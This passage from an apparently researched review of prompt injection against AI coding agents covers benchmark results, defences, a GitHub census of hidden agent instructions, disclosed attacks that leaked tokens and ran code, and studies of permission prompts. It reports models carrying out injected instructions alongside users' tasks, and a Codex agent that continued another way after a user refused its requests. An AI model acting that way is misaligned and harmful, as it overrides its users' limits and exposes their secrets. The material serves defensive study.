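A low attack success rate can also be misleading. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence of robustness. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 8.4%, but under attack it completed only 52.6% of the users' tasks, down from 75.0%. An agent can resist an attack and still fail at its task, so the UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI* scores resistance, task completion and detection separately, and *RepoGuardBench* measures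 both robustness and the quality of repairs in 2,340 runs with open-weight models.

GPT-5, by contrast, completed 94.3% of users' tasks while under attack, even though attacks succeeded in 26.3% of its runs. It often treated the attacker's instruction as a necessary preparation and carried it out alongside the user's task. A user who checked only whether the task was finished would have had little reason to suspect an attack. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs.

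Models that took more steps on harmless tasks tended to be more vulnerable (a correlation of about 0.50), but longer runs by the same model were no riskier than shorter ones. This suggests that the number of steps alone is a poor measure of risk. Risk could still grow with the number of attacks an agent encounters, because a longer run in INFUSE doesn't necessarily contain more attacks.

Nguyen and colleagues then repeated attacks that had succeeded in the simple harness in Claude Code and Codex, with the same model and task. Of 456 attacks, 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. GPT-4o-mini had about the same rate in both products. This suggests that the two commercial harnesses offer some protection, or at least present the attacks to the model differently.

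However, some of the drop would probably have happened even in the same harness. A model's choices vary between runs, so an attack that worked once may fail the next time. In the public competition, successful attacks often failed when the organisers repeated them against the same model. Retesting only the attacks that had succeeded meant starting from a success rate of 100%, so the second rate could not be higher. A fairer comparison would also repeat attacks that failed the first time, since some might succeed in the new harness.

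The researchers also tested defences on five models, using 20 attacks and up to ten especially vulnerable tasks. The attack success rate was 58.2% without a defence. Explicitly telling the model not to follow instructions in the material it read reduced this to 14.3%, and marking where each piece of text came from reduced it to 25.7%. Rephrasing the text reduced it to 41.9% but made two of the five models more vulnerable. Two separate filtering models left it at about 44%.

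Those are large reductions for simple changes, but it's still unclear whether marking text works. Singh and colleagues tried a similar method, called spotlighting, and according to the *IssueTrojanBench* blog post it didn't prevent any attacks. The effect on task completion also varied by model. The explicit warning reduced it by 16.9 points for one model and raised it by 42.4 for another. Both studies used the same attacks with and without the defence, so neither tested attacks designed to get around it.

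### What zero successes can show

The lowest rates come from a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, and published in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs used 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as theft of data or money. The company tested Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions as of 17 July 2026.

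| Model and permission mode | Successes in 720 attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 for each model | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 42 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 137 | 19.03% |

The counts for GPT-5.6 Sol are calculated from the published percentages. Trajectory Labs also tested the latest Claude models with permission checks turned off, and Anthropic reports an average attack success rate of 0.09%. If this average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent in this test. Comparing permission modes is more informative for GPT-5.6 Sol, where Auto-review reduced successful attacks by about two thirds.

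Zero successes in 720 attempts doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt has the same, independent probability p of succeeding, the probability that all 720 fail is (1 − p)^720. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^720 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.42%

The ten attempts at one scenario aren't really independent, though. They share the same attack and the same task, and a model that resists once will probably resist again. If all ten always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 separate pieces of evidence:

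(1 − p)^72 = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.1%

Here p is the share of similar scenarios in which the attack works. The right answer is between the two bounds, depending on how much the outcome varies between repetitions. Combining the three Claude models wouldn't help much, because they faced the same 72 scenarios. Both bounds also assume that future attacks will resemble those in the test, which can't be confirmed by repeating the test.

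Clustering also affects the comparison with Codex. The 42 successes against GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review could have come from as few as five scenarios. If so, the difference between five of 72 scenarios and none of 72 would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). The 137 successes with full access must have come from at least 14 scenarios, so that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

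Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, so none of the models compared faced attacks tailored to it. It isn't clear which models this favours. The attacks might work better on models closely related to Opus 4.7, or Anthropic might have trained the newer models against Opus 4.7's weaknesses.

Several other details limit what the test shows about coding. The tasks involved calling tools or using a browser through screenshots, and Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser connection instead of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Anthropic describes the results as measuring the underlying model rather than all the safeguards in a product. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at "high". OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Anthropic had a commercial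 interest in the outcome, although withholding the scenarios from it makes the comparison more credible.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

A model can reject an injected instruction because the action looks dangerous or because the instruction came from a source without the authority to give it. The second reason should be more reliable, since a harmful action can look routine. In April 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published *The Instruction Hierarchy*, which describes a method for teaching models to rank instructions by source. The system message ranks highest, followed by the user's message, and tool output ranks lowest.

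"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. When a lower-ranking instruction was compatible with the higher-ranking ones, the model learned to follow it. When they conflicted, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. The trained model was more resistant to attacks, including types it had not been trained on, but it also refused some harmless requests.

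Wallace and colleagues assumed, for simplicity, that a model should ignore any instruction it finds in web pages or tool results. This works well for an assistant that summarises a page, but a coding agent needs exceptions.

Ranking instructions by their source is now part of ordinary practice. Codex labels its messages with ranked roles, and OpenAI tests whether instructions in tool output can override those from the system, the developer or the user. The public competition suggests that training matters more than general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Specialised training doesn't guarantee resistance. Meta built SecAlign-70B to resist prompt injection, yet the competition's organisers place it among the open-weight models, which they found generally easier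 to attack than Claude and GPT.

Singh and colleagues found that the models rarely refused an instruction because of its source, so the ranking may have little influence in practice. This behavior is partly reasonable, because the user had asked the agent to fix the issue, which gives the text of the issue some delegated authority. The person who reported the bug may legitimately explain how to reproduce it and may even be right that the project needs another package. A ranking by source alone can't determine where that authority ends.

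Ye and colleagues found that models recognise roles largely by style, which suggests another limit of these tests. A model that resists mainly by recognising familiar attacks can do well on a test that contains no new ones.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences.

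The title describes the problem with a fixed test set. The attacks are written before the defence is known, and the defence's developers can then adjust it until those attacks fail. In a real attack, the defence is already in place and the attacker can keep trying. A high attack success rate on a fixed set is still evidence that the defence is weak, but a low rate may only mean that the attacks were out of date. This caution applies to the reductions in INFUSE, because its attackers could not respond to the warning or the markings, and to the zero result in Trajectory Labs' test, because the attacks had been adapted to a different model.

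One response has been to involve people who can change their approach during the test. In the public competition, participants succeeded at a roughly constant rate throughout, even against the more robust models, with no sign of running out of effective attacks. The organisers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks, and 16% worked against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro hadn't been in the competition, so participants hadn't looked for its particular weaknesses. The organisers plan to repeat the competition quarterly, with new scenarios and current models.

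Another response is to automate the adaptive attacker, as Anthropic does for its system cards. Digital Applied (2026), a web agency, quotes attack success rates of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8 from the June card. The July card gives 7.03% for Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, so comparing figures from different cards is risky, even for the same model. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes that resistance to indirect injection improved again in the next version.

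Opus 5 is the clearest example of what a fixed attack can miss. It resisted every attack in all 72 scenarios of Trajectory Labs' test, but in Anthropic's own adaptive test, the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 coding scenarios. A team that saw only the first result could easily have believed the model was immune. The tasks and safeguards also differed between the tests, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

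The success rate of adaptive attacks also depends on the type of agent. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed against Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success without safeguards would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. The much slower rise again suggests that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The difference between the two environments also means that a good coding score is weak evidence that an agent will resist injection when it can open a browser to check the website it has just changed.

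OpenAI has relied on a different kind of test, described in its GPT-5.2 system card, which tries to mislead the model with known attacks in tool output. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, and 0.910 on attacks through function calls. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that the model resisted attacks in the chat better than those that arrived through tools. Known attacks can show whether a new model has become worse, but a perfect score on them is weak evidence that an attacker would fail. GPT-5.6 Sol was vulnerable to 19.03% of Trajectory Labs' attacks when it had full access.

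Vendors also replace their models faster than outside researchers can test them. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, and Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Fable 5.2 was in the competition, IssueTrojanBench, Beyond the Payload, INFUSE or Trajectory Labs' comparison.

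## What has been found in real repositories and products?

Laboratory tests measure how often an agent follows hostile text it reads. A team's risk also depends on how often its agents encounter such text. In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo published the first large count for GitHub. They found more than 2,000 messages to AI agents hidden from people viewing the page, but only 47 attacks.

### How Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub

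They first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection. One month of GitHub activity produced 123 candidates, but 116 were false alarms, such as ordinary English that happened to match or security reports that quoted an attack. So they searched for hidden text instead. In issues, pull requests and comments, their software extracted HTML comments. In READMEs, it also looked for invisible characters, text coloured to match the background and styling that hides text.

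Their main source was a complete collection of the 95.1 million public issues and pull requests opened from June to September 2026. GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, supplied about 47.6 million more items, including comments and material from as early as August 2025. The READMEs came from the two million repositories with the most stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks. For everything except the READMEs, the search went like this:

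| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| The item contains hidden text other than routine bot markers | 4,902,477 |
| A fast model suspects that the text addresses an AI | 34,448 |
| A stronger model agrees | 13,141 |
| The text is not just a copy of the project's own template | 5,251 |
| Human reviewers confirm the finding | 2,281 |

The template check removed 60% of what the stronger model had kept. Without it, thousands of contributions would have seemed to contain instructions that the contributors wrote to an AI, when the text came from the maintainers' templates.

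Human review mattered just as much, because an automatic count would have overstated the number of attacks more than twentyfold. Of the 5,251 items that reached the reviewers, the stronger model had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but only 32 were. The reviewers found another 11 among items the model had labelled as attempts to steer what an AI writes. The study probably still missed some real attacks, because nobody reviewed the items the models had rejected earlier.

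### Four uses of hidden text

Nakibly and Babo sorted the 2,281 findings into four uses.

| Use | Findings | Share | A common example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent records that it has claimed an issue |
| Steering what an AI writes | 374 | 16% | A team sets the language of its AI reviewer |
| Defence against agents | 345 | 15% | A template tells agents to leave one part to a person |
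| Attack | 43 | 2% | An issue tries to get a triage agent to reveal its access token |

Most of the defensive text gives agents rules, and little of it tries to detect them. In the four-month collection, 56% of it told agents to leave part of the pull request to a person, such as vouching for the testing. About a third asked agents to identify themselves. Only 4% were traps, which ask for something visibly odd that would reveal an agent. Three projects wrote 69% of this text, so it reflects a few projects' policies more than general practice.

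About 40% of the steering text configures a team's own AI reviewer. Another 11% is plans that the author wrote for an AI and deliberately hid from human reviewers. These plans are harmless in intent, but they can leave a person and an agent reading different documents when they review the same pull request.

Hidden messages were much rarer in READMEs. Of the two million repositories, 107 had one. Of these messages, 80 steered what an AI writes, 23 were defensive and 4 were attacks. There were only two distinct attacks, since each also appeared in a renamed copy of its repository. One urged visitors' agents to buy a digital token. The other told coding agents to run a long installation and training job without asking the user. Nakibly and Babo also checked 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories and found no attacks.

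### Attacks are rare but well aimed

The 43 attacks in issues and pull requests amount to about one in 3.3 million items. Twenty-four of the attacks addressed a specific agent that the project ran, usually its triage agent, and 19 were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

Google's Gemini CLI project received four attacks. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and the last attack was number 28,901. At least one in about 7,200 items there was therefore an attack, more than 400 times the average rate. A triage agent on a prominent project will probably encounter hostile text eventually.

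The attackers' identities are less clear. Six attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that a command ran. Nakibly and Babo left out probes that plainly could do no harm, but they counted these six because the services can receive real secrets. Several attacks targeted projects that pay for reports of security flaws. Most of the accounts were well established, with a median age of 2.8 years among the 35 that still existed. Some of the 43 attacks may therefore be the work of researchers looking for a reward. One account filed 11 of the attacks on a single day, all in its own repositories, so there were fewer independent attackers than attacks.

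Posted attacks tend to stay up. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 were intact. The account behind the bait issues had removed seven of the eight that had disappeared, and only one targeted project had deleted an attack. Other maintainers had closed the issue, but closing an issue leaves its text where agents can still read it.

### Projects' own markers are easy to imitate

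Coordination, the most common use, grew fastest. Between June and September, it rose from 1.9 to 10.1 findings per million new issues and pull requests, and the number of projects doing it went from 11 to 69. Attacks showed no clear trend.

These projects use hidden comments as a shared notepad. In one system, several agents pick work from the same list of issues. An agent that wants an issue posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The earliest claim wins, and the other agents move on. Sometimes a model reads the hidden comment as an instruction, and sometimes a script finds it and acts on it. Project insiders wrote 94% of these comments, and the projects' own bots another 3%.

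A stranger can post the same markers, and if the agents look only at the format, one false claim could make them all skip an issue. The consequences could be worse for the 47 markers in 10 projects that record an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check. Nakibly and Babo did not see a real marker copied or test whether the projects' software checks who posted a marker, so the 47 are possible targets rather than known vulnerabilities.

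Conventional software can have the same problem. Nakibly and Babo excluded 526 markers that only conventional bots or automated checks read, because no AI was involved. An outsider could imitate those markers too if the software doesn't check who wrote them.

Unlike most prompt injection, this has a fairly simple fix. GitHub records who posted each comment and their connection to the project, so a script can ignore markers from outsiders without interpreting the text. For approvals, Nakibly and Babo recommend a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label.

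### Replaying the attacks against current models

The census records which attacks people posted but not whether they worked. To estimate that, Nakibly and Babo gave all 43 attacks to five models. Each model played the kind of agent the attack targeted and had four simulated tools, including a shell. The researchers recorded the tool calls in a single response from the model and ran none of them. They repeated every test with the HTML comments removed, for 430 runs in total.

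| Model | Carried out the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, carried out eight of the attacks (19%), one of them only in part. Seven of the eight were against a triage agent. Luna followed half of the attacks that tried to falsify a verdict but only 4 of the 19 that tried to steal secrets, perhaps because adding a label is a normal part of sorting issues. Teams have good reason to choose a small, cheap model for an agent that runs on every new issue, so Luna's score matters.

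No attack succeeded against the other four models, which is encouraging but not conclusive. By the same calculation as for Trajectory Labs' test, no successes in 43 independent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, or about 9% if the 11 nearly identical bait issues count as one attack. A single response also shows only the first step of an attack that needs several.

Some of the resistance would cause problems in practice. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items with the hidden text, compared with 6 without it. An attacker who can't redirect such an agent may still be able to stop it from processing an issue.

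No model carried out an attack once the researchers had removed the HTML comments. That result was nearly certain in advance, because every attack their search had found was in an HTML comment. It confirms that the hidden text caused the behaviour, but doesn't show that removing comments would protect an agent from attackers who write in visible text.

GitHub already removes these comments before its Copilot cloud agent reads an issue. This also removes the projects' own markers and notices, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only what outsiders have hidden.

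### Text that the census could not find

The census covers only hidden text, so it may miss the most effective attacks. The agents in Singh and colleagues' study often obeyed harmful requests that looked like normal development work. Such requests don't need to be hidden, because a maintainer might read one and see nothing wrong.

Nakibly and Babo also had no access to private repositories, and they didn't search source code, commit messages or instruction files. Their coverage of comments was thin. GH Archive once recorded most public activity, but by August 2026 it held only about 2% of the issues in their own collection. All their counts are therefore minimums, and the true number of markers is probably much higher because agents coordinate largely through comments.

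An April 2026 study of the open web has a different blind spot. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and checked the matches by grouping and manual review. They confirmed 15,387 injections, including those found through two search engines for internet-connected machines. The 1.2 billion addresses accounted for 12,075 of these, or about 10 per million addresses, compared with 16 hidden messages per million items on GitHub.

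The two rates are similar, but their units differ. The 12,075 injections came from only 285 sites, because an operator can add the same text to thousands of pages at once. Across the whole dataset, 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases.

Motives were mixed on the web too. Khodayari and colleagues counted about 4,000 injections meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 meant to identify AI visitors and 1,500 meant to improve someone's reputation. Site operators were responsible for 81% of the injections found in the main search, while comments or posts by ordinary users accounted for less than 2%. Most hidden messages on GitHub also came from insiders, but the attacks there came mainly from strangers, who can post directly where a privileged agent will read their text.

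Smaller models were also more vulnerable in this study, which ran 5,200 trials in which models summarised web pages. They followed up to 8% of the injections when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a sentence came from a hidden field, which seems to make the sentence more convincing.

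Khodayari and colleagues could find visible instructions only if they used familiar wording, and Nakibly and Babo searched only hidden text, whatever its wording. Both searches would miss a visible instruction in ordinary language, so we can't tell from either study how common such instructions are.

### Demonstrations against real products

Security researchers have shown that injections can work against widely used products. In May 2025, Invariant Labs disclosed an attack on agents connected to GitHub's MCP server, which Nakibly and Babo cite as an early example. The attack used a public issue to make the agent leak data from private repositories. The agent had legitimate access to both, so better checks on the server's software would not have kept them separate. A more direct remedy is to block access to private repositories in any session that reads strangers' issues.

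In April 2026, a researcher named Guan disclosed a group of attacks called "Comment and Control". The targets were agents in GitHub Actions, the service that runs a project's automated jobs. VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* lists what each attack exposed:

| Agent | Channel | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Anthropic key and GitHub token |
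| Gemini CLI Action | Issues and comments on them | Gemini key |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Issue text, including a hidden comment | GitHub and Copilot tokens |

In each case the secrets leaked through GitHub itself, in a comment or a code change, so a rule that let the agent contact only GitHub would not have stopped the leak.

An attack like this works only if the job has secrets to steal. GitHub withholds secrets from many jobs that a stranger's pull request can start, but according to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, most agent integrations use a type of job that receives them.

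The same article reports that Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid Guan $100, while Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500. All three companies patched their products, but at the time of the article none had published a security advisory or obtained a CVE number, the public identifier for a software flaw. Teams that rely on those notices to decide when to update would not have received one.

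Researchers presented more attacks through GitHub issues and repository files at the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026. The disclosure, summarised in PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)*, covered three products, and the weak point was different in each:

- Gemini CLI ran code before its sandbox had started.
- Claude Code leaked data through a website it was allowed to contact.
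- Codex carried an attacker's instructions from one pass of a job into the next.

These failures combined a misled model with a gap in the software around it. Vendors can fix such gaps one by one even if the model can still be misled.

The "Agentjacking" attack came through Sentry rather than GitHub. Developers use Sentry to collect error reports from their software, and many connect their coding agent to it through MCP. Sentry accepts reports from outside by design, since errors often happen in website visitors' browsers. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) described how a false report could lead an agent to run an attacker's code on the developer's machine. The developer only had to ask the agent to fix outstanding errors.

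Muncaster (2026) reports in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that Tenet had an 85% success rate across agents that included Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Muncaster doesn't give the number of attempts or define success, so the rate is hard to compare with published experiments. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations whose Sentry projects would accept a false report, but an organisation is at risk only if a coding agent reads its reports.

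Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, calls its work "controlled testing", but SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. If so, the demonstration reached agents doing real work, which makes it stronger evidence than a simulation and closer to an actual attack.

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Forkast reports that, according to Tenet, Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter for one particular piece of text, which attackers can easily get around by changing the wording. Sentry's position is still understandable, because it can't accept errors from the public and also guarantee that every report is honest. The agent's harness is better placed to limit what the agent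 can do after reading a report.

None of these accounts names anyone who lost data or money to a malicious attacker. PointGuard AI says nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation of the August flaws at the time, which doesn't rule out isolated victims. The public record here consists of demonstrations that worked without known harm and a few dozen real attempts on GitHub whose results nobody has reported. That is too little evidence to estimate how often injection harms someone.

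### Flaws that act before the model reads anything

On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws in seven coding agents that don't involve prompt injection. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), Git, the program that tracks changes in a repository, has a performance setting that names a command for Git to run, and the repository's own configuration can supply that setting. Coding agents call Git in the background to find out which files have changed, so a malicious repository could make the developer's machine run a command the attacker chose.

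The command ran with the user's privileges, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. In goose, an open-source agent, it ran before the software had contacted a model, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026). Even a model that resisted every known injection could not have stopped it. The flaws resemble Plugin4Shell in this respect, and injection tests would not detect either problem.

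Cloning a repository, the usual way to download one, doesn't copy this configuration. The attack therefore works only if the victim receives the complete folder, for instance in an archive or through a shared drive, and opens it with an agent. This rules out many casual attacks, but a developer who receives a client's project as a zip file could still be attacked.

By then, the makers of goose, Codex and Cursor had released fixes. Anthropic had fixed one route in Claude Code, but a second, through its cloud review command, was still open when Manifold retested it on 1 September. The flaws in Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build were also still open.

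Microsoft had already fixed the underlying problem in its code editor, VS Code, in 2021 by running no Git commands until the user says they trust the folder. Paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, argues that Anthropic chose a weaker fix. Claude Code removed dangerous settings in each place where it called Git, instead of waiting for the user's decision. Every new feature that calls Git therefore needs the same protection, and the cloud review command didn't have it.

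Claude Code's history supports this argument. A November 2025 version no longer ran the relevant Git command before the user approved the folder, but Manifold found the old behaviour again in a June 2026 version, as The Hacker News reports. Anthropic then fixed it a second time. Paddo tested a later version with a harmless command and found that this route no longer worked, but did not test the cloud review.

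Microsoft's approach would protect all these features at once, because none of them could call Git until the user had answered whether they trust the folder. The user would still have to decide this before the agent had examined the folder.

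## Do confirmation prompts and automated reviewers stop harmful actions?

Besides asking the user whether to trust a folder, a harness can ask for approval before the agent runs a command or changes a file. The user can then stop a harmful action, whether it comes from an injected instruction, a forgotten rule or the agent's own mistake, but only if they notice that something is wrong. In Anthropic's test of more than 1,000 people, most didn't notice, and vendors have started to give the decision to a second model instead.

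### What the user decides and sees

Coding agents use four main forms of confirmation, often in combination.

| Form | When the user decides | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Approval per action | Each time the agent needs permission | The command or proposed edit, with a choice to approve or refuse it |
| Reusable rules | In advance, or by choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt | The pattern the rule covers, such as all commands that begin with a certain word. Later actions that match an "allow" rule run without a prompt |
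| Approval of a plan | Before the work begins | A description of what the agent intends to do, but not every command it will run |
| Approval of risky actions only | When an action crosses a set boundary, or an automated reviewer keeps blocking the agent | Nothing for most actions, then an occasional prompt |

Agents very commonly ask users to approve individual actions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products had some form of approval during the work as of April 2026. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that offered little insight or control.

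Claude Code has since moved towards the automated reviewer. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has six permission modes, from manual approval to one that skips permission checks. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code start in auto mode on every plan. If a hostile repository's settings file would turn the checks off, Claude Code starts in manual mode instead.

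### People approve almost every prompt

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. It takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

Even a careful reviewer may approve nearly every command, because most are harmless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it received, and boredom can't explain that rate. The 39% figure suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step, because they may reject a plan just because they dislike its design.

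Anthropic's controlled study is better evidence, since every participant saw a command they should have refused. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, even if the tester approved it.

The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so having these testers double-check its approvals would have caught few of its mistakes.

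Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to prompts that have nearly always been harmless. But fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, since they missed about five in six even at the start.

The study probably understates what a careful developer can do. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose by clicking "approve". They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default, and did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Even so, these weaknesses don't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

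### What developers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time.

About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Deadlines and familiarity reduce their attention. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeats the point of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

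People who volunteer for a survey about permissions may be unusually interested in them and may overestimate how careful they are. But their answers show a limitation of the 97% figure, which averages over routine and risky requests. Users could approve nearly everything and still be careful with the few requests that worry them.

Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent, either. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the limit they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a user who stops an agent from opening a password file may also want to stop it from getting the password somewhere else.

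### Reusable rules often postpone the decision

A rule can spare the user from answering the same question repeatedly, but many users write rules that permit far more than they need. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. It reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as permissive, because a Python program can also delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

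*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people are safer when they write their own permission rules for an AI agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested.

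One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model had passed to them, including all seven that went too far. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

The third group did worst, blocking 97 of 245 excessive actions (39.6%). The group that reviewed every action blocked 59.6%, and the group with the model blocked 53.9%. After Yan adjusted for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the third group and the group that reviewed every action remained statistically significant.

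The rules failed mostly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at a prompt. None of the day's tasks required access to private information, so choosing "never" for that category would not have blocked any of them, but 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never".

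Choosing "ask" was reasonable because nobody knew which requests would come up, but it may have felt safer than it was. When an excessive action reached a prompt, people who had written rules approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for those who reviewed everything. The comparison is imperfect because the rule-writers saw only the actions their own rules had left open.

People who reviewed every action in Yan's study did much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions of each action instead of commands, and they answered only 18 prompts. More than a third of the actions were excessive, which often reminded them that something might be wrong. A developer may answer hundreds of harmless prompts before a dangerous one appears.

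### Prompts show commands, not their effects

Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action if the prompt doesn't make the harm visible. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files or had flaws that could let them do so. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. Some involved both.

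In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file. The confirmation prompt showed a dense line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched the result. It also had an option to turn off future prompts for that editing command. A prompt showing the old and new text would have been much easier to judge.

Approval is a useful check only to the extent that the harness shows what it will actually run. A short command can reveal little of this. For example, a request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

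Where the outcome was known, 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in these reports involved losses that the user couldn't recover. The reports can't show how often confirmation prompts fail, because people rarely file a report when a prompt works.

Zhong and colleagues propose moving much of the review to the end. Their system, YoloFS, holds every file change in a separate area until the user accepts it. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other 3, the change seemed to fit the task, but the user could still reject it. YoloFS still has to ask before the agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can undo a leak.

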